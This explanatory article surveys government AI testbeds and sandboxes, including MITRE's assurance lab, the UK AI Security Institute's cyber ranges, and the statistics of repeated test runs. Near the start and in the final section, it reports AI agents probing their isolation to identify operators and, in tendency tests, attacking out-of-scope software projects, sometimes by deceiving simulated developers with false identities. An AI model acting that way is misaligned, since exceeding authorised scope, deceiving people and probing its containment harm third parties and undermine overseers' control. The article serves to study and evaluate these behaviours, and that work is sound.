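# Government AI testbeds and sandboxes: what they test, and how they trade assurance against speed

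## What government AI testbeds and sandboxes are

Government AI testbeds and sandboxes are facilities and supervised schemes for trying out AI systems before or early in their general use. At one such facility, engineers from MITRE, a US non-profit corporation, built a prototype hospital robot that finds a patient's room and takes vital signs by camera. In their first analysis, they identified two serious hazards: the robot could mistake one patient for another, or get lost on the way. They redesigned it to guard against both, listed 58 risks in the finished system, and tested it in simulation, on the robot itself and with human participants. They concluded that the design controlled the risks adequately but could still improve (Robbins, Eris and colleagues, *AI Assurance*, 2024).

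Governments run or pay for AI tests for different reasons. Agencies want to know whether a system will work for their staff before they buy it. Regulators want to know whether a new product fits rules written before it existed. Since 2023, several governments have also wanted to know what the most capable general-purpose models can do, including what harm they could help someone commit. Separate institutions serve these needs, and the terms they use overlap in confusing ways.

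### Three meanings of "sandbox", and some other terms

A *testbed* is a facility with equipment, data and staff for running repeatable tests on AI systems. "Sandbox" is harder to define because official documents use it for three different things.

Lawyers and regulators use "sandbox" to mean a *regulatory sandbox*, a supervised scheme in which a regulator lets firms try a product for a limited time, sometimes with relaxed rules. Marcelin's *AI regulatory sandboxes* describes the version in the European Union's AI Act of 2024. A public authority sets up a controlled framework in which a company develops, trains and tests an innovative AI system for a limited period, following a plan and, where appropriate, in real-world conditions.

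To software engineers, a sandbox is a computing environment cut off from outside systems, so that a program's actions have no effect beyond it. *Isolated test environment* is a clearer name. Isolation is a matter of degree. In 2026, staff at the UK's AI Security Institute put an open-source AI agent called OpenClaw into such an environment, and it worked out the institute's name and the identity of a human operator despite the staff's initial countermeasures.

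"Sandbox" can also mean a shared computing facility with models and tools, where people build and try applications. MITRE has one called SIREN, which offers example applications built on language models and methods for scoring their answers. So an agency that announces an "AI sandbox" may be offering relief from a rule, a sealed environment, or a place to experiment.

*AI assurance* means finding, measuring and managing an AI system's risks so that others can justifiably rely on it. MITRE (2024) applies the term to a system's whole life, and covers both safety and effectiveness. On this view, a hospital robot that is safe but wastes nurses' time still has an assurance problem.

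Assurance draws on several kinds of test. In *red-teaming*, people or programs act as adversaries, such as criminals, to find a system's failures. A *human-in-the-loop experiment* measures how people perform when they work with an AI system, which matters because an accurate system can still mislead a hurried user. MITRE's software for these experiments records what participants do on screen, matches those events to behaviours of interest, and presents questions to them during the experiment. Researchers can compare the same people with and without the tool, or compare separate groups. They often want to measure *uplift*, the difference between what people can achieve with an AI system and without it. In *shadow mode*, a system runs on real work but its outputs do not affect decisions, so testers can observe it under realistic conditions without the danger.

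### Four kinds of facility

The facilities differ in who hosts them and what they accept for testing. They differ most in what happens after testing, because few of them can require anyone to act on the results.

| Kind of facility | Hosts | What enters | What leaves | Does the result bind anyone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assurance laboratory | MITRE, for US federal agencies | A system that an agency plans to use or already uses | A risk assessment and an assurance plan | No. The agency or a regulator decides |
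| Frontier-model institute | UK AI Security Institute; US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | New general-purpose models, often before release | Findings for governments and developers, some of them public | No. Developers cooperate under voluntary arrangements |
| Regulatory sandbox | UK financial and medicines regulators; national authorities under the EU AI Act | A firm's product, with a test plan | Advice to the firm, lessons for the regulator and, in the EU, an exit report | Not by itself, though the host may also enforce the rules |
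| Sector test site | Partner organisations in the EU's Testing and Experimentation Facilities | Products close to market | Test results and help with compliance | No. Results can support product certification |

MITRE's AI Assurance and Discovery Lab, in McLean, Virginia, is the main example of an assurance laboratory. MITRE is a non-profit that operates federally funded research and development centres. The US government pays these centres for long-term technical work, but private organisations run them. MITRE can therefore examine a federal system and advise on it, but it cannot license or ban the system because it is not a government agency.

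Agencies can bring the laboratory a system at any stage, from an idea to a fielded product, according to MITRE's *AI Assurance & Discovery Lab*. At the opening, MITRE said that private companies would soon be able to do the same. Participants leave with an assurance plan that describes the system and its intended uses, sets out its risks, and specifies who will monitor it and how they will handle incidents. The plan also lists the kinds of later changes that should trigger a new round of assurance. Medical-device regulators have a related instrument, the *predetermined change control plan*, which lists future product changes that the assessor has agreed in advance need no new approval.

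None of this settles whether the system goes into service. Robbins and colleagues accept that some of the people affected may find the remaining risk too high, and they leave it to regulators to authorise deployment. A US agency must also give an *authorisation to operate*, a formal security approval, before it uses any information system. A good laboratory report can inform that approval but does not replace it.

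Frontier-model institutes test what a model could do, whoever uses it, rather than whether it suits a particular job. A *frontier model* is a general-purpose AI model at or near the level of the most capable ones, and *pre-release testing* is government evaluation of such a model before its developer offers it to the public. To measure cyber skills, the UK's AI Security Institute tests models on *cyber ranges*, which are simulated computer networks built for practising or measuring attack and defence. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute had studied more than 30 frontier systems over two years by the end of 2025. In mid-2026 it reported having more than 100 technical staff and £66 million in funding a year.

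These results do not apply directly to an agency's purchase. In the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, officials stressed that the findings come from controlled tests and are not an assessment of real-world risk. Robbins and colleagues argue that experts may understand a general-purpose model's general risks well and still not know what it will get wrong in a specific mission. An agency that uses a well-studied model for benefit claims still has to test it on that task.

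The UK government kept the institute's powers narrow from the start. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) ruled out a regulatory role and said the institute would not declare any system "safe" or take responsibility for release decisions. The institute also has no legal power to make companies hand over their models, so it depends on their goodwill (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, 2026). *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in the UK's arrangements, including the lack of power to demand access to models and the lack of power to stop a dangerous system.

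The American counterpart, CAISI, sits within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement and standards agency. It too works through voluntary agreements with developers, and NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes any changes they make in response as "voluntary product improvements". Its unclassified work concentrates on risks that evaluators can demonstrate, such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which uses the centre's newest name, also lists assessing adversaries' AI systems for back doors and foreign influence, a task that the UK institute's founding paper did not include. The centre also has an agreement to support evaluation when federal agencies buy AI, so its work now overlaps with that of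 the assurance laboratories.

Regulatory sandboxes accept products from firms for testing. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority runs one for financial services, and the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency runs the AI Airlock for medical devices that use AI. In the EU version, the firm and the authority agree a plan and then test under supervision, and an exit report records what they did and learned. *AI regulatory sandboxes*, from Germany's federal network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, allows for physical, digital and mixed forms. Regulators come closer to having binding power than any other host, because the officials who advise the firm may work for the authority that later enforces the law. An exit report is evidence of compliance but not a permit, and the product must still meet the EU AI Act and any other applicable law before it goes on sale.

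### The EU's sector test sites

The EU's Testing and Experimentation Facilities are the most physical of the four kinds. The European Commission and the member states fund four facilities, each for one sector: AgrifoodTEF for farming and food, TEF-Health for medicine, AI-MATTERS for manufacturing, and CitCom.ai for cities, including energy and transport. Each is a network of sites, and together they have locations in 16 member states. The European Commission's *Testing and Experimentation Facilities* lists budgets of €40 million to €60 million per project and more than €220 million in all. Half of each budget comes from the Digital Europe Programme, an EU fund for digital technology, and the rest from other EU money, national or regional governments, or the partners' own resources, according to the European Commission's *Testing and Experimentation Facilities (TEFs)*.

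They accept software and machines, such as robots, at technology readiness levels 6 to 8. Engineers use this nine-step scale to describe maturity. At level 6 a team has demonstrated the technology in a relevant environment, and at level 8 the system is complete and qualified. A company with only an idea is too early for these sites, though it could go to a laboratory like MITRE's. Companies get access to equipment that they could not easily assemble themselves. At the smart-cities facility, this includes traffic management platforms, real city infrastructure and digital twins, which are software models of real objects or places, according to Connected Automated Driving's *AI Testing and Experimentation Facilities for Smart Cities & Communities* (2026).

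The testing is subsidised, and companies access it through a single portal. LNE, the French national testing laboratory, says the services also prepare small firms for the AI Act and can lead to CE marking, by which a manufacturer declares that a product meets EU requirements. The sites can also support regulatory sandboxes by supplying the equipment, while the national authority supervises.

The Commission said it created the sites to bring trustworthy AI to market more quickly, whereas the UK institute's founders wanted to prevent advances in AI from surprising the country. A facility meant to help customers may use similar methods to one meant to find dangers, but stop testing at a different point.

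### Where these institutions came from

The regulatory sandbox is the oldest of the four. The Financial Conduct Authority opened the first in 2016, for financial technology firms, and regulators in transport, energy, telecommunications and health later adopted the idea. The European Commission included it in its proposal for the AI Act in April 2021. Spain opened its sandbox in 2025 with 12 high-risk systems, but when the researcher Deirdre Ahern reviewed progress that August, 16 of the 27 member states had not yet announced plans, as Marcelin notes. EU legislators have since moved the deadline for national sandboxes from August 2026 to 2 August 2027, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*.

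Meanwhile, the Commission refined the concept for its test sites in expert workshops in 2020 and 2021. In the United States, *Creating an AI Testbed for Government* (Huang, 2022) proposed a federal testbed for the models that agencies buy, because the country had no uniform way to check that they were secure and robust. MITRE opened its laboratory on 25 March 2024 with a similar purpose. The corporation had already worked on AI for about ten years, and its AI assurance lead, Miles Thompson, told FedScoop that the opening turned this work into a service. Its chief technology officer, Charles Clancy, suggested that the laboratory could be the blueprint for a national network.

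Governments began founding institutes for frontier AI models in 2023. The UK set up its AI Safety Institute that November, and the United States followed with an institute of the same name inside NIST. The two agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly, and in November they published the results of a pre-release test they had run together on a model from the US company Anthropic. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count ten other countries that have since created similar bodies.

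Both institutes have changed their names. The British one became the AI Security Institute in 2025. In June of that year the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, re-established the American one as CAISI, according to NIST. In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "superintelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", which caused confusion among them (Giella, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, 2026). CAISI is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, though most of its published evaluations carry the older name.

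### Two ways for a tester to be wrong

A tester can pass a system that turns out to be harmful, or hold back one that would have been useful, and testing for longer to avoid the first error makes the second more harmful. Suppose a laboratory could spend one more month on a system. The month is well spent if the system has a dangerous fault and the extra tests find it. If the system is sound, everyone who would have used it loses a month's benefit, which is the *cost of delay*. Leaving aside what the tests cost, the extra month is worthwhile when the chance of a fault, times the chance of catching it, times the harm avoided, exceeds the chance that the system is sound times a month's benefit. Testers seldom know these quantities well, and the answer for a tool that searches policy documents will differ from the answer for a model that could help someone attack a power grid. The Business, Innovation,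 Science and Trade Committee argues that AI will not spread through the economy unless people trust it. If that is right, faster adoption later will make up for some of the time spent on testing.

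## Deciding which risks to test

No laboratory has time to test everything about a system, so it must choose which failures to look for. MITRE's AI Assurance and Discovery Lab has published its method for choosing in detail, including the interviewers' script. Miles Thompson told Stars and Stripes (2024) that agencies often asked MITRE staff for one-off assessments of AI systems before the laboratory existed, and that MITRE set it up to handle such requests.

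Robbins and colleagues divide the work into four stages: discovering what needs assurance, ranking the risks, evaluating them and managing them. Staff repeat the stages until the system reaches the level of assurance they want, writing the assurance plan as they go. They can also stop early. In the laboratory's pilot studies, the report from the first stage was useful by itself because it helped people deal with problems sooner.

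### Describing the system and listing its risks

Deciding which risks to test begins with an interview with the client, the person or organization that brings the system to the laboratory. *Risk Discovery Protocol for AI Assurance (v1.0)* (Ward, Stanley and colleagues, 2024) sets out the questions. Interviewers ask what problem the client wants to solve before they ask how the system works. They write down the system's workflow in three to six steps, mark the points where people interact with it, and ask what would happen if everything went right.

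Government AI testbeds start with the mission when deciding which risks to test because, as Robbins and colleagues argue, assuring AI in general is neither useful nor feasible. A drone's flight software has to meet aviation rules that don't apply to a tool for searching policy documents, even if both contain similar models.

Next, the client lists concerns and gives a reason for each. The reason can be something the client has observed, a past incident or published research, but the interviewers also accept "authority" and "tradition". The interviewers then go through a chart of common risks with the client to look for more concerns. MITRE's slides about the laboratory (2024) sort these risks into seven groups. The examples below come from its three published cases.

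| Risk group | What the system should do | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Not endanger life, health, property or the environment | A robot records one patient's readings under another's name |
| Secure | Resist tampering, theft and easy circumvention | An identity checker accepts falsified data |
| Reliable | Perform consistently and be available when needed | A camera captures some documents properly and others badly |
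| Robust | Perform in varying conditions | A microscope's AI struggles when the lighting changes |
| Equitable | Not promote harmful biases | Face matching works less well for some groups |
| Interpretable | Produce outputs that people can understand in context | Staff cannot tell why the system rejected a traveller |
| Privacy-enhanced | Let people control the use of their information | None reported |

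The chart has since grown. MITRE's *The AI Assurance Landscape (v1.0)* draws on more than 50 existing frameworks and lists 66 specific needs in 11 categories. The new categories include accountability, effectiveness and respect for social norms.

Interviewers should also show the client up to three similar past cases, in the hope that these will prompt a new concern. In October 2024 the library of past cases was still being planned. Until it held more than about 25 cases, staff would have to find comparisons from experience or by matching simple categories, such as the type of algorithm.

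### Ranking the risks

If the list has ten or more needs, the interviewers ask the client to rank them by level of concern and keep about six. For each one, the client describes the worst credible result of leaving it unaddressed and rates how severe that result would be, from negligible to multiple catastrophic harms. The client then rates how likely the result is, using one of two scales.

| Likelihood | Scale 1: harms per year | Scale 2: harms per use |
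|---|---|---|
| Very high | More than 100 | One in every use |
| High | 10 to 100 | Up to one per use, at least one in 10 |
| Moderate | 1 to 10 | Between one in 10 and one in 100 |
| Low | Less than one, but more than one in 10 years | Between one in 100 and one in 1,000 |
| Very low | Less than one in 10 years | Less than one in 1,000 |

Ward and colleagues let the client pick whichever scale makes more sense to them, and the choice can greatly change the rating. Suppose an identity checker handles two million people a year and causes a serious harm once in every 10,000 uses. That is 200 harms a year, which is "very high" on the yearly scale, but the same fault is "very low" on the other. For a widely used system the yearly scale seems better, since it counts everyone who is harmed.

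The interviewers use a NIST table to combine severity and likelihood into a risk level, and the client says what level would be acceptable. Ward and colleagues suggest first ranking the risks by the gap between the two levels, though the client can change the order. The interviewers then ask how the ratings would change once the system is in regular use. A fault that delays a developer by an afternoon during a trial might seriously harm a patient later.

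### Choosing measurements, testing and fixing

Robbins and colleagues say that every assurance requirement must be testable. Staff can search the laboratory's knowledge base of metrics, datasets, methods and tools to choose measurements. They should test each component alone, then the whole system, then the system with users, and finally the system in operational settings, because parts that pass separately can fail together. How rigorous the tests need to be depends on their purpose. Letting people try a paper prototype may be enough for an early idea, but testers would normally want to know how often a finished product fails before an agency buys it.

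The laboratory has two instrumented rooms where staff can simulate a workplace and observe people using an AI system. They can synchronise the rooms with MITRE's software for human-in-the-loop experiments. The whole facility can host 50 people in person and 4,000 remotely, according to Stars and Stripes. Staff can also use clusters of graphics processors and MITRE's Federal AI Sandbox, a larger computer for training models. For red-teaming they use ATLAS, MITRE's public collection of adversaries' tactics against AI systems.

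NIST has tried a more standardised design. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, describes a pilot in which five organisations submitted seven applications. The testers used three set scenarios (TV Spoilers, Meal Planner and Pathfinder) and three levels of testing (model tests, red-teaming and field tests). Set scenarios make it easier to compare applications. MITRE's tests fit the client's mission better, but its reports for two clients with similar products may not be comparable.

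After testing, the client and the laboratory decide what to do about each risk. They can change the system, restrict its access to sensitive data, train its users, or avoid the risky use. They then assess the risk that remains. The assurance plan sets out who carries out and approves each activity, with what resources and by when. It also covers how staff will track the correct version of each component, which matters because test results for one version of a model may not hold for the next.

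### The augmented-reality microscope

In the first published case, a company had built AI into a microscope to make cancer diagnosis faster and more accurate. The AI's results appeared over the user's view of the sample. MITRE's team studied common tasks in pathology and wrote software that imitated poor conditions by varying the images' focus and lighting and adding two lens faults, chromatic aberration (coloured distortion) and vignetting (a dark halo that obscures cells). These changes caused problems in identifying potentially cancerous cells. MITRE gave the company a report on the risks and possible fixes, and suggested refining the product before anyone used it in a clinic.

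MITRE did not publish how strong the changes were or how many cells the system missed under each. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) shows that such numbers can be informative. It tested a model that outlines structures in microscope images against seven kinds of image change. Blur, noise and compression did little damage, but strong changes in contrast, brightness and stain colour did more. The Dice score measures how well the model's outlines overlap the correct ones, where 1 is a perfect match. With the strongest change in contrast, the score was 0.88 overall but only 0.26 at the boundaries. A tester who looked only at the overall score would have missed how badly the model placed the edges. If MITRE's microscope behaved the same way, a hospital would gain more from consistent lighting and staining than from sharper focus, but the published case lacks the data to check this.

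The Defense Innovation Unit's *AI-Enabled Microscopes Demonstrate the Potential for More Timely and Accurate Cancer Detection* (2023) reports that pathologists at the Department of Veterans Affairs made more accurate diagnoses with AI assistance. MITRE does not name the product in its own case, but it may be the same microscope, since *Sharper Vision for Cancer* names MITRE among the places studying the Defense Department's device. If so, both findings could still be right, because the AI could help pathologists when the image is good and mislead them when it is poor.

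### The identity-document review

MITRE also reviewed systems that check identity documents at airports and transport hubs, and identified four risks. Cameras might capture documents and faces inconsistently, and face matching might work better for some demographic groups than for others. Staff might be unable to see how the system reached a decision. They might also misjudge its reliability, and so ignore it or trust it too much.

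The review also found that document checkers are vulnerable to falsified data. For high-security uses, MITRE suggested looking up the document in an online database, so that a forger would need a matching record as well as a convincing card.

MITRE did not name the systems or publish error rates, but the Department of Homeland Security has published some for its own systems. ExecutiveGov (2025) reports that the department found no performance problems for any demographic group with the machines that check identity documents at airport checkpoints. In a separate prototype for pre-approved travellers, face detection accuracy varied between 88% and 97%. These results are compatible with MITRE's review, because unequal performance is a sensible risk to list for any face-matching system, and a test may then show that a particular system does not have the problem. Biometric Update's *DHS selfie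 biometrics evaluation for remote IDV shows range in performance* describes a department test in which some systems matched selfies to identity photos much better than others. An agency choosing between products therefore needs test results as well as a list of risks.

### The hospital robot

The laboratory's best-documented case is a robot that takes patients' vital signs. MITRE bought a general-purpose robot and added its own software. A clinician assigns the robot a patient, and it enters the readings in that patient's medical record. From the start, the team considered risks beyond physical safety, such as the risk that patients and clinicians might refuse to accept the robot if it wasted people's time.

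The two main hazards worried the team for different reasons. If the robot mistook one patient for another, it could put readings in the wrong medical record and lead a clinician to give the wrong treatment. If the robot got lost, the harm would usually be smaller, such as delayed care or wasted time, but the team expected this to happen often.

To prevent mistaken identity, the team combined several checks that hospitals already use, such as wristbands, names and dates of birth. Robbins and colleagues say that harm would now require a series of unlikely, independent failures. If three independent checks each failed once in 100 times, all three would fail together once in a million. Real checks may be less independent, because a confused patient might say yes to both the wrong name and the wrong date of birth. To stop the robot getting lost, the team added a separate positioning system, similar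 to indoor GPS, to check its location.

The new parts could also fail, so the team repeated the process. MITRE's slides imply that the team picked the two main hazards from its list of 58 risks, but the technical paper places that count after the redesign. The team concluded that the design controlled the risks, but published no failure rates from before and after the changes to support this. It also wrote a plan for later updates, with a review and automatic tests before each change, but did not use it during the pilot.

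### Where the method can fail

Staff cannot test a risk that nobody has thought of, and Robbins and colleagues accept that knowledge of AI risks will be far from complete for some time. The chart and the past cases help staff identify risks, but what they find still depends a lot on who takes part. Interviewers ask clients what end users might worry about, but clients can only guess, and it would be much better to ask the users directly.

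Specialists can also miss a risk that lies between their fields. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a robot that passes two separate reviews. A security team finds no ordinary software flaws, and a safety board finds the mechanical parts reliable, but neither checks whether an attacker could make the robot move dangerously by putting a misleading pattern in front of its sensors. Kapusta and colleagues want developers to combine all the evidence in a single argument that the system will do its job without unacceptable risk. They also suggest a shared database of common AI hazards. This would help with known hazards but not with new ones, which require monitoring after release. NIST (2026) has published a mathematical proof, based on Gödel's reasoning about incompleteness, in support of continuously monitoring and updating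 the security of AI systems.

The ranking has another weakness that is easier to avoid. When the list is long, the client cuts it to about six needs before rating severity or likelihood, so a rare but catastrophic failure can drop out because it does not worry the client much. Quickly rating the severity of every need before the cut would be an easy improvement. Asking only for the worst credible result also leaves out information, since the pilots showed that one problem can lead to several harms of differing severity and likelihood.

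Some concerns have no obvious measurement. In one pilot, the designers had not captured enough specialist knowledge about the task, which made the system's outputs less valid. Robbins and colleagues doubt that a knowledge base of metrics would cover problems like this. They also note that there is no standard for how much assurance a system needs, given how much harm it could do.

The three cases show that the method can find problems, but they are weak evidence that it prevents harm. Robbins and colleagues themselves call the pilots "lightweight, rapid investigations". To show a reduction in harm, researchers would have to compare systems that went through the process with similar ones that did not. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) has a similar gap. It describes trials of another framework on a company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating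 housing, and interviews with experts. These gave early evidence that the framework was usable and revealed problems specific to each tool, but they did not test what happened to the people seeking housing.

### MITRE's assurance work since 2024

Since these cases, the laboratory has mainly published methods, including the interview protocol, which MITRE posted in April 2025. MITRE also operates a federally funded health research centre, through which it has studied AI assurance with the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency. NIH (2026) describes pilots on real research projects, which found that scientists lacked clear guidance and standard tests for AI and spent a lot of time building their own tools. NIH's record of the pilot report lists contributors including Oak Ridge National Laboratory, Massachusetts General Hospital and several universities.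 NIH and MITRE recommended a shared assurance laboratory to develop tests, benchmarks and guidance for researchers. MITRE has an interest in this recommendation, since it already runs such a laboratory and wants others to copy it.

MITRE's slides list a healthcare AI assurance laboratory at UMass, dated April 2024, as a product of its blueprint. The Coalition for Health AI, led by a former MITRE physician, proposed a nationwide network of such laboratories in late 2023 but later dropped the plan, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs*.

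## Testing in simulated environments

After choosing a risk, a laboratory often tests for it in simulation first, because a failure there harms nobody and staff can repeat the test many times. The simulation can be as simple as the degraded images MITRE's team made for its microscope, or as elaborate as the cyber ranges of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which can imitate a company's whole computer network.

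### How a simulated test works

Testers first build the environment. For a cyber range, they connect virtual machines (computers imitated in software) into a network and add accounts, files and defences. They then give the model a goal and connect it to a *scaffold*, a program that passes the model's commands to tools, such as a command line, and returns the results. The model uses these results to choose its next command, and continues until it reaches the goal or uses up its budget. Testers usually set the budget in tokens, the short pieces of text that language models read and write. They run the test several times because a model may succeed on one run and fail on the next.

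The simplest score is whether the model reached the goal. On a long task, testers can also count milestones. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, describe how this works at AISI, where several of them are based. One of AISI's ranges has 32 milestones. Models learn whether they have finished the whole task, but get no feedback on partial progress that might guide them.

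A model's test score can depend on its token budget, the number of tokens it is allowed to use. McFadyen and colleagues gave models between ten and a thousand times the usual number of tokens on a set of difficult tests, including two of cyber skills. Scores rose substantially on many tests, and newer models reached higher scores at large budgets. A low score may therefore mean that the model ran out of tokens, and a tester who keeps the same small budget may increasingly underestimate new models. McFadyen and colleagues want testers to report scores across a range of budgets instead of a single number.

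The tests described so far are *capability tests*, which measure what a model can do when told to try. A *tendency test* measures what a model does when nobody has asked for the behaviour in question. In a capability test of hacking, staff switch off the model's safeguards, tell it to break in and give it plenty of time. In a tendency test, they give it a legitimate task and leave it an opportunity to misbehave. A model that can hack when told to may rarely do so unasked, and a capability test would not reveal that.

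### The Last Ones

The institute's earlier cyber tests were mostly "capture-the-flag" tasks, in which a model must find a weakness in a system and retrieve hidden data. No model could complete the expert-level tasks before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed them in 73% of attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. But each task tests a single skill, and an attack on a real company can take dozens of steps across many machines.

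The institute built The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a small corporate network. It has 32 steps, which staff estimated would take people about 20 hours to complete. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all the steps, which it did in 3 of 10 runs. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. If staff had recorded only complete successes, Opus 4.6 would have scored zero, the same as much weaker models.

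A drawback of counting milestones is that a model that gets stuck early never reaches the later steps. AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, tested attacks on operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. Mythos Preview failed to complete it in April, but it got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part. AISI acknowledged that this failure was weak evidence about the model's ability to attack industrial equipment.

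Soon afterwards, Anthropic gave the institute a newer version of the same model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. MITRE's assurance plans track component versions because versions can differ in this way.

The institute concluded only that, in the April test, Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them. The ranges had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms in a real company.

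### Zero Energy

The institute's next major range, Zero Energy, simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Unlike earlier ranges, it had no weak route planted by staff for the model to find. Its designers analysed likely threats and put the design through a security review. The aim was to test whether models could find and exploit a way through such a network by themselves (AISI, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). Zorz reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) that the security company SpecterOps helped to build the range and that the National Cyber Security Centre, the UK government's cyber agency, helped to review its architecture. Staff gave each model the goal of taking administrative control of the research part of the network, and no further guidance.

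AISI spent five months designing, building and securing its Zero Energy range, and expected it to stay difficult for much longer than it did. Two OpenAI models solved it the first time staff used it. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reported the results on 1 December.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
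| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

A computing infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). Some news coverage contrasted those five hours with the five months it took to build the test. *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (Thesis9, 2026) points out that this compares passing a test with building one, and does not show how long human attackers would have needed.

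The token budget affected these results too. The median run by GPT-6.2 Astra used 73.1 million tokens. If staff had stopped every run at 50 million, the limit they used for capture-the-flag tasks, they would have recorded at least half of its successes as failures. The institute accepts that GPT-5.6 Sol might also have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions.

Several features of the test made the attack easier than it would be against a well-run company. The most awkward was a network configuration error that let the models reach internal systems from the start, when the designers had meant them to break in from outside first. The models still had no passwords, but they began roughly where an attacker would be after gaining a foothold. The result is therefore good evidence that they can take over a network from a foothold, but much weaker evidence that they can gain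 one. The institute plans to test the two abilities separately in the next version.

The range had automatic protection on its machines but no security team, human or AI, to notice an intruder and respond. Staff had also turned off a built-in Windows protection because it worked badly in the simulation, and the systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. A test like this cannot show whether the models could stay hidden or keep their access once somebody was looking for them.

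Other conditions held the models back. They had no internet access, and the institute thinks a better scaffold, a bigger budget or a human guide could all have improved the results. It calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", as quoted in Thesis9. The size of the network could have helped or hindered the models, since a small network has fewer ways in but also less to search.

The institute also tested the models with their cyber safeguards off. This is the right choice for a capability test, because it measures what someone could do after getting around the safeguards. The test could not have measured the models' skill if they had refused every request. Ordinary users would not get the same help, so the 100% success rate does not show how much the public version would help a criminal.

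A government worried about delay may care about the timetable as much as the score. Staff tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release, over four days from 10 to 13 November. The twelve runs had a median length of 15 hours, so several must have run at once. Building the environment was the slow part, taking five months, but a facility can do most of that work before a new model arrives.

### What repeated runs can prove

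Twelve successes in 12 runs do not prove that a model always succeeds. If the runs are independent and the model's true chance of success on each is *p*, the chance of 12 successes in a row is *p*¹². This is about 5% when *p* is 78%, and less when *p* is lower, so the true rate is above about 78% with 95% confidence. For 11 successes in 11 runs, the lower bound is 76%. It would have been 66% if GPT-6 Astra's interrupted run had counted as a failure.

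The same reasoning applies to failures. If a model's true success rate is *p*, the chance that it fails all *n* attempts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly 3 divided by *n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 100 failures in a row, the true success rate could still be as high as 3%. The rule gives slightly high values when *n* is small. For 12 failures it gives 25%, while the exact answer is 22%.

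This makes it expensive to show that a model is safe from its failed attempts. To be 95% confident that a model succeeds less than once in 1,000 attempts, testers would need about 3,000 attempts without a success. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost, that comes to about half a million dollars for one range, which is more than most laboratories would spend on a single question.

Rare successes matter because an attacker can try repeatedly. If a model succeeds on 10% of runs, testers who run it ten times have a 35% chance of seeing no successes. An attacker who tries 20 times has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once, if the attempts are independent. On a live network they might not be, since a failed attempt could alert the defenders.

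Small numbers of runs also make it hard to compare models. The first version of Mythos Preview solved The Last Ones in 3 of 10 runs, and the second version in 6 of 10. If the two were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this wide more than a third of the time. The doubled score is therefore weak evidence by itself, but the second version was probably better, because it also finished Cooling Tower, which no model had done before.

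All 12 runs by GPT-6.2 Astra took place on one network with the same configuration error, so the 78% applies only to that network under those conditions. More runs on it would not show how often the model would succeed against companies in general. To estimate that, the institute would need many different ranges, which would be slow and costly to build.

### A tendency test: the supply-chain simulations

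In 2026 several AI systems attacked real outside targets during cyber evaluations, although their testers had asked them only to complete the evaluation. Before GPT-6 Astra's public release, AISI tested whether it would behave the same way. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes how staff gave the model a cybersecurity exercise with a list of permitted targets and watched whether it would attack open-source software projects that were not on the list. This would be a *supply-chain attack*, one that reaches its victims through software they rely on.

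The environment was very different from Zero Energy. Other language models simulated the computers and the people, so there was no real network for the attack to damage. Staff also switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, the filters meant to block such activity, to see what the model would attempt without them.

In the UK AISI simulations described in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026), GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on an out-of-scope project in 29.2% of runs. In some runs, it used false identities to deceive the simulated developers. GPT-5.6 Sol completed an attack in 6.3% of runs, and the older GPT-5.5 completed none in a smaller set of tests. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, GPT-5.5's result would be good evidence of a lower rate than Sol's only if it was tested in about 46 runs or more.

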